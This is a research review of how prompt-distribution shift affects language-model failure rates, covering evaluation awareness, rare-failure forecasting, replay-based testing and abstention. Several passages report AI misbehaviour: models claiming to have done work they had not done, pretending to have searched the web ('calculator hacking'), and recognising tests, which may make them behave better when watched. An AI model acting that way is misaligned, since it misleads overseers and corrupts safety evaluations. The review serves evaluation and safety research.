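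In a related analysis of five OpenAI models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates predicted from WildChat and the actual rates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rates. The errors were much larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have completed work that the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to how little WildChat resembles current use in those areas. The tools may also have behaved differently in the simulation, since Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to the test environment rather than the prompts.

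Neither OpenAI study calculated a distance such as MAUVE between the old and new prompts. The studies show that a change in prompts can alter how often a current model fails, but not whether any of the distance measures would have predicted how much the failure rate changed.

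## Where distance and performance come apart

Two sets of prompts can be close together even though one is much harder for a model. The distance between them depends only on their text, but the model's performance also depends on the task. For example, "What does this clause mean?" and "Would a court enforce this clause?" look similar, but a model may answer one well and the other badly.

Yauney and colleagues constructed an extreme case from 1,000 posts on two Stack Exchange forums, one about bicycles and the other about theoretical computer science. Telling which forum a post came from is easy, but when they asked whether it was posted before or after noon, the model's accuracy was no better than chance. The posts were the same, so their similarity to the training data hardly changed. The harder MATH-Perturb problems are a less artificial case, because they require different reasoning from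 the original problems but keep much of the wording. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the term λ accounts for cases like these, where the inputs stay similar but the correct answers change.

### A broad test of similarity

Yauney and colleagues tested whether models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data. They first translated the forum posts into several languages, which changed the similarity but kept the task the same. The model was Pythia-6.9B, pretrained on a mostly English collection called the Pile. Its accuracy was highest in English, which was also closest to the Pile in token frequencies. Accuracy fell gradually as they translated more of each post. They saw a similar trend on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. However, the distance mostly separated English from the other languages and could not rank the others.

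They then compared about 16 different multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection that includes logic puzzles and fact checking. They correlated six measures of similarity with the scores of three models, two of which they tested both with and without solved examples in the prompt. None of the 30 correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and some had the wrong sign. Pythia, for instance, tended to score lower on tasks closer to its training data, as measured by MAUVE (a rank correlation of −0.36).

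With so few tasks, this test would miss most real relations. After the correction, a correlation had to reach about 0.72 to count as significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in ten.

The results for Flan-T5 XL, the best-performing of the three models, are also compatible with a relation between distance and performance. Its scores correlated at −0.67 with the KL divergence between word pairs in the task and in the pretraining data, meaning that it tended to do worse on more distant tasks. For T5 v1.1 XL, which had the same pretraining data but no instruction tuning, the correlation was −0.10. The distances were identical for both models, so the difference must come from their scores. Yauney and colleagues point out that a model that does badly on every task can't show any effect of similarity, which might explain the weak correlation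 for T5 v1.1. But −0.67 is the strongest of 30 correlations, so its size may be partly due to chance.

The similarity measures also disagreed with one another. MAUVE and the average closest match by embedding should both be higher for more similar tasks, but their correlation was −0.48 for one pretraining collection and −0.38 for the other. Neither correlation is significant, but developers could well rank the tasks differently depending on which measure they used.

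Comparing examples within a task removes differences in difficulty between tasks. The examples that Pythia got right were not significantly closer to any document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. Yauney and colleagues also found no relation between a fine-tuned T5 model's performance and similarity to either its pretraining or its fine-tuning data. Examples within a task still differ in difficulty, which could hide a small effect of similarity.

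Yauney and colleagues do not rule out that similarity helps. They tested models with at most about 7 billion parameters and suggest that similarity may matter more in larger ones. All of their benchmark tasks may also have been so close to the pretraining data that the remaining differences were too small to matter.

### Small changes in wording

Rewording an instruction keeps the task and its difficulty the same, so a large change in accuracy is harder to attribute to the task itself. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write thousands of versions of task instructions and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. Wording had a statistically significant effect on the tested models' performance on 21 of 25 tasks.

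Some of the largest effects came from changing one word. The scores below are for two sizes of Flan-T5, an older instruction-tuned model, when asked to write a word without a given letter:

| Instruction | Flan-T5-large | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Write a word that excludes the letter… | 54% | 19% |
| Write a word that lacks the letter… | 12% | 81% |

The instruction is eight words long, counting the letter. Changing one word shifts the word frequencies by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.087 nats, almost the same as the 0.086 in the coding and legal example, where accuracy fell by 12 points. Here, one model fell by 42 points and the other rose by 62. A distance that depends only on the prompts is the same for both models, so it can't predict both changes.

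Mizrahi and colleagues picked these pairs to illustrate large differences, and the scores are consistent with a test of only 26 prompts, one for each letter, so the sizes of the differences are only approximate. But averaged across instructions, the same edit still lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

Even formatting can affect performance. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only things like capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. A distance based on word counts that ignore case and punctuation would be zero for many of these changes. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, and the median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Chance could account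 for part of a typical spread, but not for the large ones. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 70% and each were tested on a separate set of 1,000 examples, the best and worst would differ by about 4.5 points on average.

### Is the sensitivity real?

Some of these drops may come from the scoring. In one of Mizrahi and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to say which of two words was longer, and its score rose from 4% to 70% when they put quotation marks around the words. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 4% suggests that either the model almost always chose the wrong word or the scoring script failed to recognise most of its correct answers.

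Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation with seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each model on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge model, which checked whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, conventional scores ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. On mathematics problems, where conventional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

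Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. This is convincing for average accuracy on questions with a known answer, and human grades of a sample of the answers agreed closely with the judge's. Individual answers are less stable. In the human grading, all 12 templates led to the same grade on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On the remaining questions, a model was right with some templates and wrong with others, but the average hardly moves because these changes mostly cancel out.

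The newest model in that study dates from April 2025, so the study doesn't show how much rewording affects current models. The effect is also harder to measure in alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery, because they often have no single correct answer and a change of framing can alter what counts as a good response. Testers would need to run the original prompt many times to see how much its score varies without any rewording, and then check whether rewording changes the score by more than that.

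Changing the form of a question can have a large effect even when the subject stays the same. In *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art-history questions taken from teaching and exam materials, models that score above 94% on multiple-choice questions can score below 25% when completing a text and below 10% when finding errors in one. Guessing helps only with multiple choice, but it can't account for a difference this large. A developer who tracked only topics would miss the change in format, because all three formats cover art history.

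### Large distances with little change

In *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts*, Waldis and Gurevych (2023) held out one topic, domain or language at a time and found that the opposite also happens. They measured distance by sorting embedded texts into two clusters and checking how well the clusters matched the split between training and test texts. A value near 0 means no match beyond chance, and 100 means a perfect match. They also measured how much the mix of correct labels differed between the training and test texts.

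The scores below are for DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned for each task. The "familiar" score comes from random splits, where training and test texts come from the same mix. Each topic or domain is the test set once, so on average both scores cover roughly the same texts, and differences in difficulty should mostly cancel out.

| Task and what they held out | Text distance | Label difference | Familiar | Held out | Drop |
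|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual reviews, product type | 72.4 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 90.9 | 1.2 |
| Similar arguments, topic | 75.8 | 0.4 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 3.0 |
| Classifying arguments, topic | 28.7 | 1.6 | 75.2 | 64.0 | 11.2 |
| Whether one text follows from another, dataset | 40.4 | 12.8 | 95.4 | 55.6 | 39.8 |
| Stance on an issue, type of source | 86.7 | 70.8 | 63.3 | 29.6 | 33.7 |

New product types were far from the familiar ones in text distance, but a model that had learned to recognise praise and complaints could still recognise them. Across all eleven shifts, the rank correlation with the drop in performance is 0.37 for text distance and 0.84 for label difference. Eleven shifts are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast suggests that changes in the answers mattered more than changes in the text. A developer with only ungraded prompts can't see how the answers have changed.

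Holding out a language gave a text distance near zero because the multilingual embedding model placed texts by meaning. Performance also dropped only slightly, by 0.8 points for reviews and 2.4 for political comments. For Yauney and colleagues' mostly English model, changing the language hurt performance considerably. Whether a difference between prompts matters therefore depends on the model as well as the prompts.

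*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuned models on seven tasks, each with several domains. For identifying opinions about particular features of a product or service, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between domains was 0.27, and scores dropped by an average of 23 points when models moved to a new domain. For answering questions about Wikipedia passages, the average divergence was slightly higher, at 0.30, but the average drop was only 0.6 points. The averages cover every pair of domains in both directions, so harder domains can't explain the contrast. The tasks differ in how much a model has to learn from its own domain.

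### Why earlier studies could predict accuracy

Before large language models, researchers had some success predicting accuracy from distance. Van Asch and Daelemans (2010), in *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*, tested several measures for this purpose. A later paper, *An analytical approach to similarity measure selection*, describes their result as a linear correlation between similarity and accuracy at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Elsahar and Gallé also had some success in 2019 with a classifier-based distance.

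*Domain Divergences* (2020) made a wider comparison, with 12 measures and DistilBERT, a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tuned on one domain and tested on others. *Domain Divergences* covers 130 such pairings across three tasks. These are some of the correlations between distance and the drop in performance:

| Measure | Parts of speech | Names of people, places etc. | Positive or negative reviews |
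|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Simple word counts correlated with the performance drops about as well as more elaborate measures did, but even the best correlation accounts for only about half of the variation.

These studies had several advantages. Each correlation covers a single task, so the researchers never had to compare different tasks, such as logic puzzles and translation. They also trained the model for the task on one known domain, which gave it a clear source distribution. For parts of speech, distance probably measures one of the direct causes of the errors. A model has to guess the label of an unseen word from the context, and new domains contain more unseen words. *Domain Divergences* reports results consistent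 with an earlier claim that unseen words explain these errors. A current chatbot has seen nearly every common word, so differences in vocabulary should be less useful in helping a developer predict where it will fail.

Calderon and colleagues also found that distance correlated more strongly with the drop in performance in tasks where the average drop was larger. *Domain Divergences* warns that its datasets overlapped, and that differences in the mix of labels might explain some of the relation between distance and performance.

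### Separating difficulty from distance

Defenders of distance measures can reply that distance does predict performance, provided that the task and its difficulty stay the same. Calderon and colleagues' definitions make it possible to test this. In the terms used here, they show that

performance gap = oracle gap + difference in difficulty

where the difference in difficulty is the accuracy of a model trained and tested on P minus the accuracy of a model trained and tested on Q. In the coding and legal example, the oracle gap is zero, so the whole performance gap comes from difficulty.

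A symmetric distance cannot predict the difficulty term. Suppose one company's prompts are all about coding, another's are all about law, and a model scores 0.9 on coding and 0.6 on law. The performance gap is 0.3 from the first company to the second and −0.3 from the second to the first, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693 nats in both directions. If a study includes every pair in both directions, the differences in difficulty cancel out at each distance, so their correlation with distance is zero. At best, a symmetric distance can predict the oracle gap, and differences in difficulty add variation to the performance gap that the distance cannot explain.

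Calderon and colleagues' results fit this argument. The table gives rank correlations averaged over their seven tasks, with the lowest and highest task in brackets:

| Correlation between | Fine-tuned models | Models given four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and performance gap | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.53) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.20) |
| Distance and oracle gap | 0.31 (0.02 to 0.73) | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
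| Difficulty and performance gap | 0.82 (0.51 to 0.98) | 0.90 (0.79 to 0.99) |

The values in the bottom row are high partly because difficulty is one of the two terms that make up the performance gap. The row still shows that when a model did worse on a new domain, it was usually mainly because the domain was harder. For fine-tuned models, the correlation with distance roughly doubled once difficulty was removed, but remained low for most tasks.

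The right-hand column includes models much larger than those Yauney and colleagues tested, among them Llama-2-70B and GPT-4. These results are not enough to tell whether distance predicts the performance of large models. The only shift was that the four solved examples in the prompt came from a different domain than the question. For these models, Calderon and colleagues used three domains per task, which gives only three distinct distances. The average drops were between 0.1 and 3.4 points, so there was little change to predict.

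### What a fair test would control

Across the studies, the reply holds up only in part:

| Comparison | Same task? | Difficulty controlled? | Did distance track performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, different training corpora (Kim and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |
| One task in several languages (Yauney and colleagues) | yes | mostly | yes, mainly English against the rest |
| Edited versions of a passage (Wu and colleagues) | yes | mostly | usually, to varying degrees |
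| Examples within a task (Yauney and colleagues) | yes | partly | no |
| Oracle gap between domains, fine-tuned models (Calderon and colleagues) | yes | yes | in some tasks |
| Held-out topics, domains and languages (Waldis and Gurevych) | no | mostly | weakly |
| Different benchmark tasks (Yauney and colleagues) | no | no | not detectably |

Distance tracks performance most clearly in comparisons that keep the questions the same and change the language, the passage or the training data. Rewording also keeps the questions the same, but whether distance tracks performance then depends on the grading. Conventional scoring can show huge changes in performance at tiny distances, while the judge that Hua and colleagues used gives changes in average accuracy about as small as the distances. Controlling for the task and its difficulty is not enough, because distance was still nearly useless for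 some tasks with the fine-tuned models.

A fair test on current chatbots would therefore need a separate measure of difficulty. LENS gets one by training an oracle on the target prompts, but outsiders can't retrain most commercial models. An easier option is to give both sets of prompts to people or to other models. If the chatbot's accuracy falls by 12 points and theirs does too, the new prompts are probably just harder. Other models are an imperfect control, because they may have been trained on much the same data, so the same prompts may be unfamiliar to them too. Subtracting their drop would then hide part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

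The researchers should compare the judge's grades with human grades on both sets of prompts, and run some prompts repeatedly to see how much scores vary without any shift. They should also choose the distance measure and the embedding before they see the grades. If they try 30 combinations of measures and models, as Yauney and colleagues did, they would need nearly 60 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Sixty pairs of domains would not be enough if some pairs share a domain, because those pairs are not independent.

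Finally, the test should fit the relation between distance and accuracy on some shifts, then use it to predict accuracy on others, in percentage points. The predictions should beat the baseline of assuming no change, and also the tougher baseline of grading about 20 random answers from the target.

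## Rare failures and the difference between tests and use

The studies so far mostly measure average performance, where a change of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters. It matters a great deal when a single failure is costly. Suppose a model fails dangerously on one prompt in a million, and then a new kind of prompt, on which it always fails, comes to make up 0.1% of what it receives. The failure rate becomes

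0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would go from 1,000 failures a day to a million.

The total variation distance here is 0.001, so the bound on the gap is valid and almost exact. But 1,000 prompts are too few to distinguish a distance of 0.001 from zero. A sample of that size contains one of the new prompts on average, and 37% of the time it contains none. Even if the developer's categories separated the new prompts from the rest, the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be about 0.00035 nats, barely above the noise floor of 0.00025 nats for two categories and samples of this size.

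Grading answers works better. If one answer in 1,000 is a failure, 1,000 graded answers would include at least one failure 63% of the time, and a single failure would be strong evidence that the old rate no longer holds. The number of graded answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure is about three divided by the failure rate. Sheahan and Carroll give the corresponding rate for their 100,000 conversations as 0.003%. For a failure rate of one in a million, a developer would have to grade about three million answers.

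### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by using more than a pass or a fail from each prompt. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost certainly pass a test that samples one answer, but its probability of failing is still 0.0001. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more prompts:

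1. Estimate p for each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability that the model gives to one specific harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

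The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have a p of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10^−4. On this line, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast p is therefore 0.002 (10^−2.67) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.017 (10^−1.78) for the worst of 100,000.

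Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each, and they measured the response of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off by a factor of ten:

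| Forecast | Extrapolating the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among all prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold (1,000 test prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from 900, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, this fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

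Most of these figures concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but covers only one of many ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

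All of this assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say explicitly that they studied a change in the number of prompts, not in their kind. In the example above, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts was 0.017. If 0.1% of those prompts (about 100) were of a new kind with a p of 0.5, the true value would be at least 0.5. The ten prompts that determine the line would probably include none of the new kind.

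### Can models tell tests from real use?

Developers write many test prompts to provoke failures, so the collection of test prompts (P) already differs from the prompts people send (Q) before any user changes habits. A model that can tell P from Q is acting as the kind of classifier used to compute the proxy A-distance, and its accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance between them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low.

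*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell whether a transcript came from an evaluation, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. It reports AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

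An AUROC of A is possible only if the total variation distance is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). For 0.89 this is 0.53, so the total variation bound would allow the failure rate in use to be 53 percentage points higher than in the tests. However, the distance is between whole transcripts, which include a model's answers, and some of it is unrelated to what users ask. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model wrote the answers. Every judge rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models. The study's evaluation transcripts also contained more short questions and answers, and its real ones more coding sessions, which could make the two sets easier to separate.

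A model's internal activations can contain information about whether a prompt is a test, even when no one asks the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of six models. In each model, the classifier for the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

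Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish between tests that a model may recognise from the environment, such as an implausible reply from a simulated tool, and tests it may recognise from the task itself, since a model may rarely see a high-stakes request outside a test. They took logs of staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) using Claude Code, a coding assistant, and had a simulator rerun the same tasks. When shown one real and one simulated transcript, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. By the conversion above, 62% implies a distance of at least 0.13, though a better classifier might reveal a larger distance.

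When the tasks matched, these models could detect little difference between the simulation and real use. But when the simulator ran scenarios that gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research, every model tested judged them more test-like than real use. Better simulation can't remove that part of the shift. Souly and colleagues argue that it does no harm if the same tasks also occur in deployment, because they would arouse the same suspicion there.

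### Tests built from past conversations

Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem. Williams and colleagues do this by having a new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. They also asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts were evaluations. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The total variation distance between each evaluation group and real conversations is therefore above 0.93. GPT-5.2 wrote all the answers, so a difference in who wrote them can't explain the gap. Its reasoning mostly cited the format, such as exam-style questions. The replay result is for the easiest case, however, because GPT-5.2 was replaying conversations from its own period of use.

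Predicting what happens after release is a harder test of the replays. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence that the method predicts well, because some types of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and repeating the previous release's rates could also give a high correlation.

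Compared with that simpler forecast, the results for GPT-5.4 were mixed:

| Types of misbehaviour | Replay closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 |
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |

Over all 20 types, replaying conversations was not significantly better than assuming no change. It did help for types whose rates changed a lot, but nobody knows in advance which types those will be, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on them. The direction of change is a fairer test. When rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

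The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute this error, like most of their large ones, mainly to the simulation. Tools are hard to simulate because their outputs depend on files and websites that may have changed. In a separate test on coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a GPT-5.4 judge compared real and simulated continuations and mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to online services.

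Like any method based on sampling, this one can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this only helps if past conversations contain the kind of prompt that causes the failure. In its announcement of the method, OpenAI still recommends traditional evaluations for severe but rare risks.

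Other laboratories have started to examine or use this approach. Anthropic lists a resampling-based evaluation of destructive actions in one of its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Li and colleagues found that regenerating the end of a conversation did not remove the traces of the model that wrote the original, even when they replaced the last nine messages. This should matter most for outsiders who replay one company's conversations using another company's model.

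Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by running them on 10,000 WildChat prompts and having a judge model look for any misaligned behaviour. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations. The rank correlation was 0.97, which is surprising because many of the WildChat prompts are plain greetings. One explanation is that responses to everyday prompts reveal something about behaviour in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as made-up facts. If so, even an average over high-stakes tests would be a poor measure of the rare failures those tests are meant to find.

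### Prompts chosen by an attacker

An attacker who finds one prompt that works can send that prompt every time. The target distribution then puts all its probability on that prompt, so the overall failure rate equals the model's failure rate on it. This can be 100% even if the failure rate across ordinary prompts is one in a million. The total variation distance is almost 1 and the importance weight is one divided by the prompt's tiny probability under P, so none of the bounds on averages rules this out.

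The prompt doesn't have to work reliably, because even a 1% success rate gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. Attackers also try new types of prompt after a developer blocks old ones, so the developer's response to a sample of last month's attacks can make that sample out of date. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who keep using the same method.

A limit that covers attackers has to hold for each prompt separately. If every prompt in a set has a failure probability of at most c, the average can't exceed c, however an attacker chooses from that set. Random testing can't establish such a limit, because a million successes don't rule out a failure on the next prompt. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* reaches the same conclusion about safety arguments based on average behaviour. It lists training on adversarial prompts as a partial remedy, which can generalise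 poorly and make models worse at ordinary tasks. Developers can also search for failures, but Jones and colleagues note that they may look in the wrong places or find failures too rare to occur in practice.

### Keeping a low error rate after release

Some proposed training methods, such as having models debate each other in front of a judge, come with proofs that the trained model will have a property like honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. These proofs apply to the training distribution, so AISI asks how to keep the error rate at ε in ordinary use after deployment.

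Importance weights show what this would take. If no prompt is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, and the loss on each prompt stays the same, then

error rate on Q ≤ B · ε

The total variation bound adds to the old error rate, but this one multiplies it, so it stays useful when ε is tiny. In the coding and legal example, B is 3, so a failure rate of one in a million could rise to at most three in a million, as long as the mix within each topic stays the same. But if 0.1% of prompts are of a kind that never occurred under P, the limit becomes B · ε + 0.001, and the second term is about 300 times the first.

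Continuing to train the model on the prompts it receives would reduce the shift, but AISI points out that this limits only the average error, so individual errors can still occur. In its agenda, AISI asks whether similar methods could check candidate actions before the model takes them, and whether developers could restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases.

### Abstaining and raising an alarm

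The extra 0.001 would disappear if the model declined to answer the new prompts. In selective prediction, a model answers only when a score, such as its confidence, is above a threshold. A developer can set the threshold using graded prompts from P. If the model then answers 3,000 further prompts from P without a mistake, its error rate on answered prompts is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds only for P, because the model may be just as confident on new prompts and wrong about all of them.

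A stricter rule gives a guarantee for any target distribution. Under this rule, the system answers a new question only if all the classifiers in some class that fit every graded source example agree on the answer. If the correct classifier is among them, every answer given is right, even if an attacker chose the question. Plaut's coffee robot would stop at the vase, because these classifiers would disagree about breaking it. But a large language model could represent so many functions that, for almost any new prompt, some that fit all the source examples would disagree, so the rule would refuse nearly everything. Less strict versions refuse less often by allowing a small error rate, but their guarantees also depend on the assumption that the correct answers follow a rule in the class.

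Testable learning under distribution shift makes one decision for the whole collection of prompts. The method takes graded examples from P and ungraded ones from Q, and either raises an alarm or returns a classifier. It has two guarantees, each of which holds with high probability. If it raises no alarm, the classifier's error on Q is small, apart from a term that depends on λ, as in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. If the inputs from Q have the same distribution as those from P, it raises no alarm, but it may raise one when the distributions differ in a harmless way.

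The known efficient methods compare averages of simple functions of the inputs, and their guarantees cover simple classifiers with well-behaved source data, such as data from a Gaussian distribution. Nobody has such a guarantee for a large language model. Detecting rare changes would also take large samples, because the method can't detect a change in prompts that aren't in the sample. If a kind of prompt makes up a millionth of Q, a sample needs three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of that kind, though the prompts don't need to be graded.

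Practical detectors lack these guarantees, and some do badly when the change is subtle. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor. Asking for help when the agent's highest action probability was low worked moderately well, as did asking at random moments during play. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. Asking at random moments worked partly because running to the wall does no harm in this game, so a late request for help was still useful.

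Even a good detector would do poorly in the example at the start of this section. Suppose it catches 90% of the new prompts and wrongly stops 5% of the others. The failure rate falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, still about 100 times the original rate. At a billion prompts a day, the model would refuse about 51 million, of which fewer than 2% would be of the new kind. To bring the failure rate down to about two in a million, the detector would have to catch 99.9% of the new prompts. AISI also notes that each refusal removes a difficult case from the answers that developers could have learned from.
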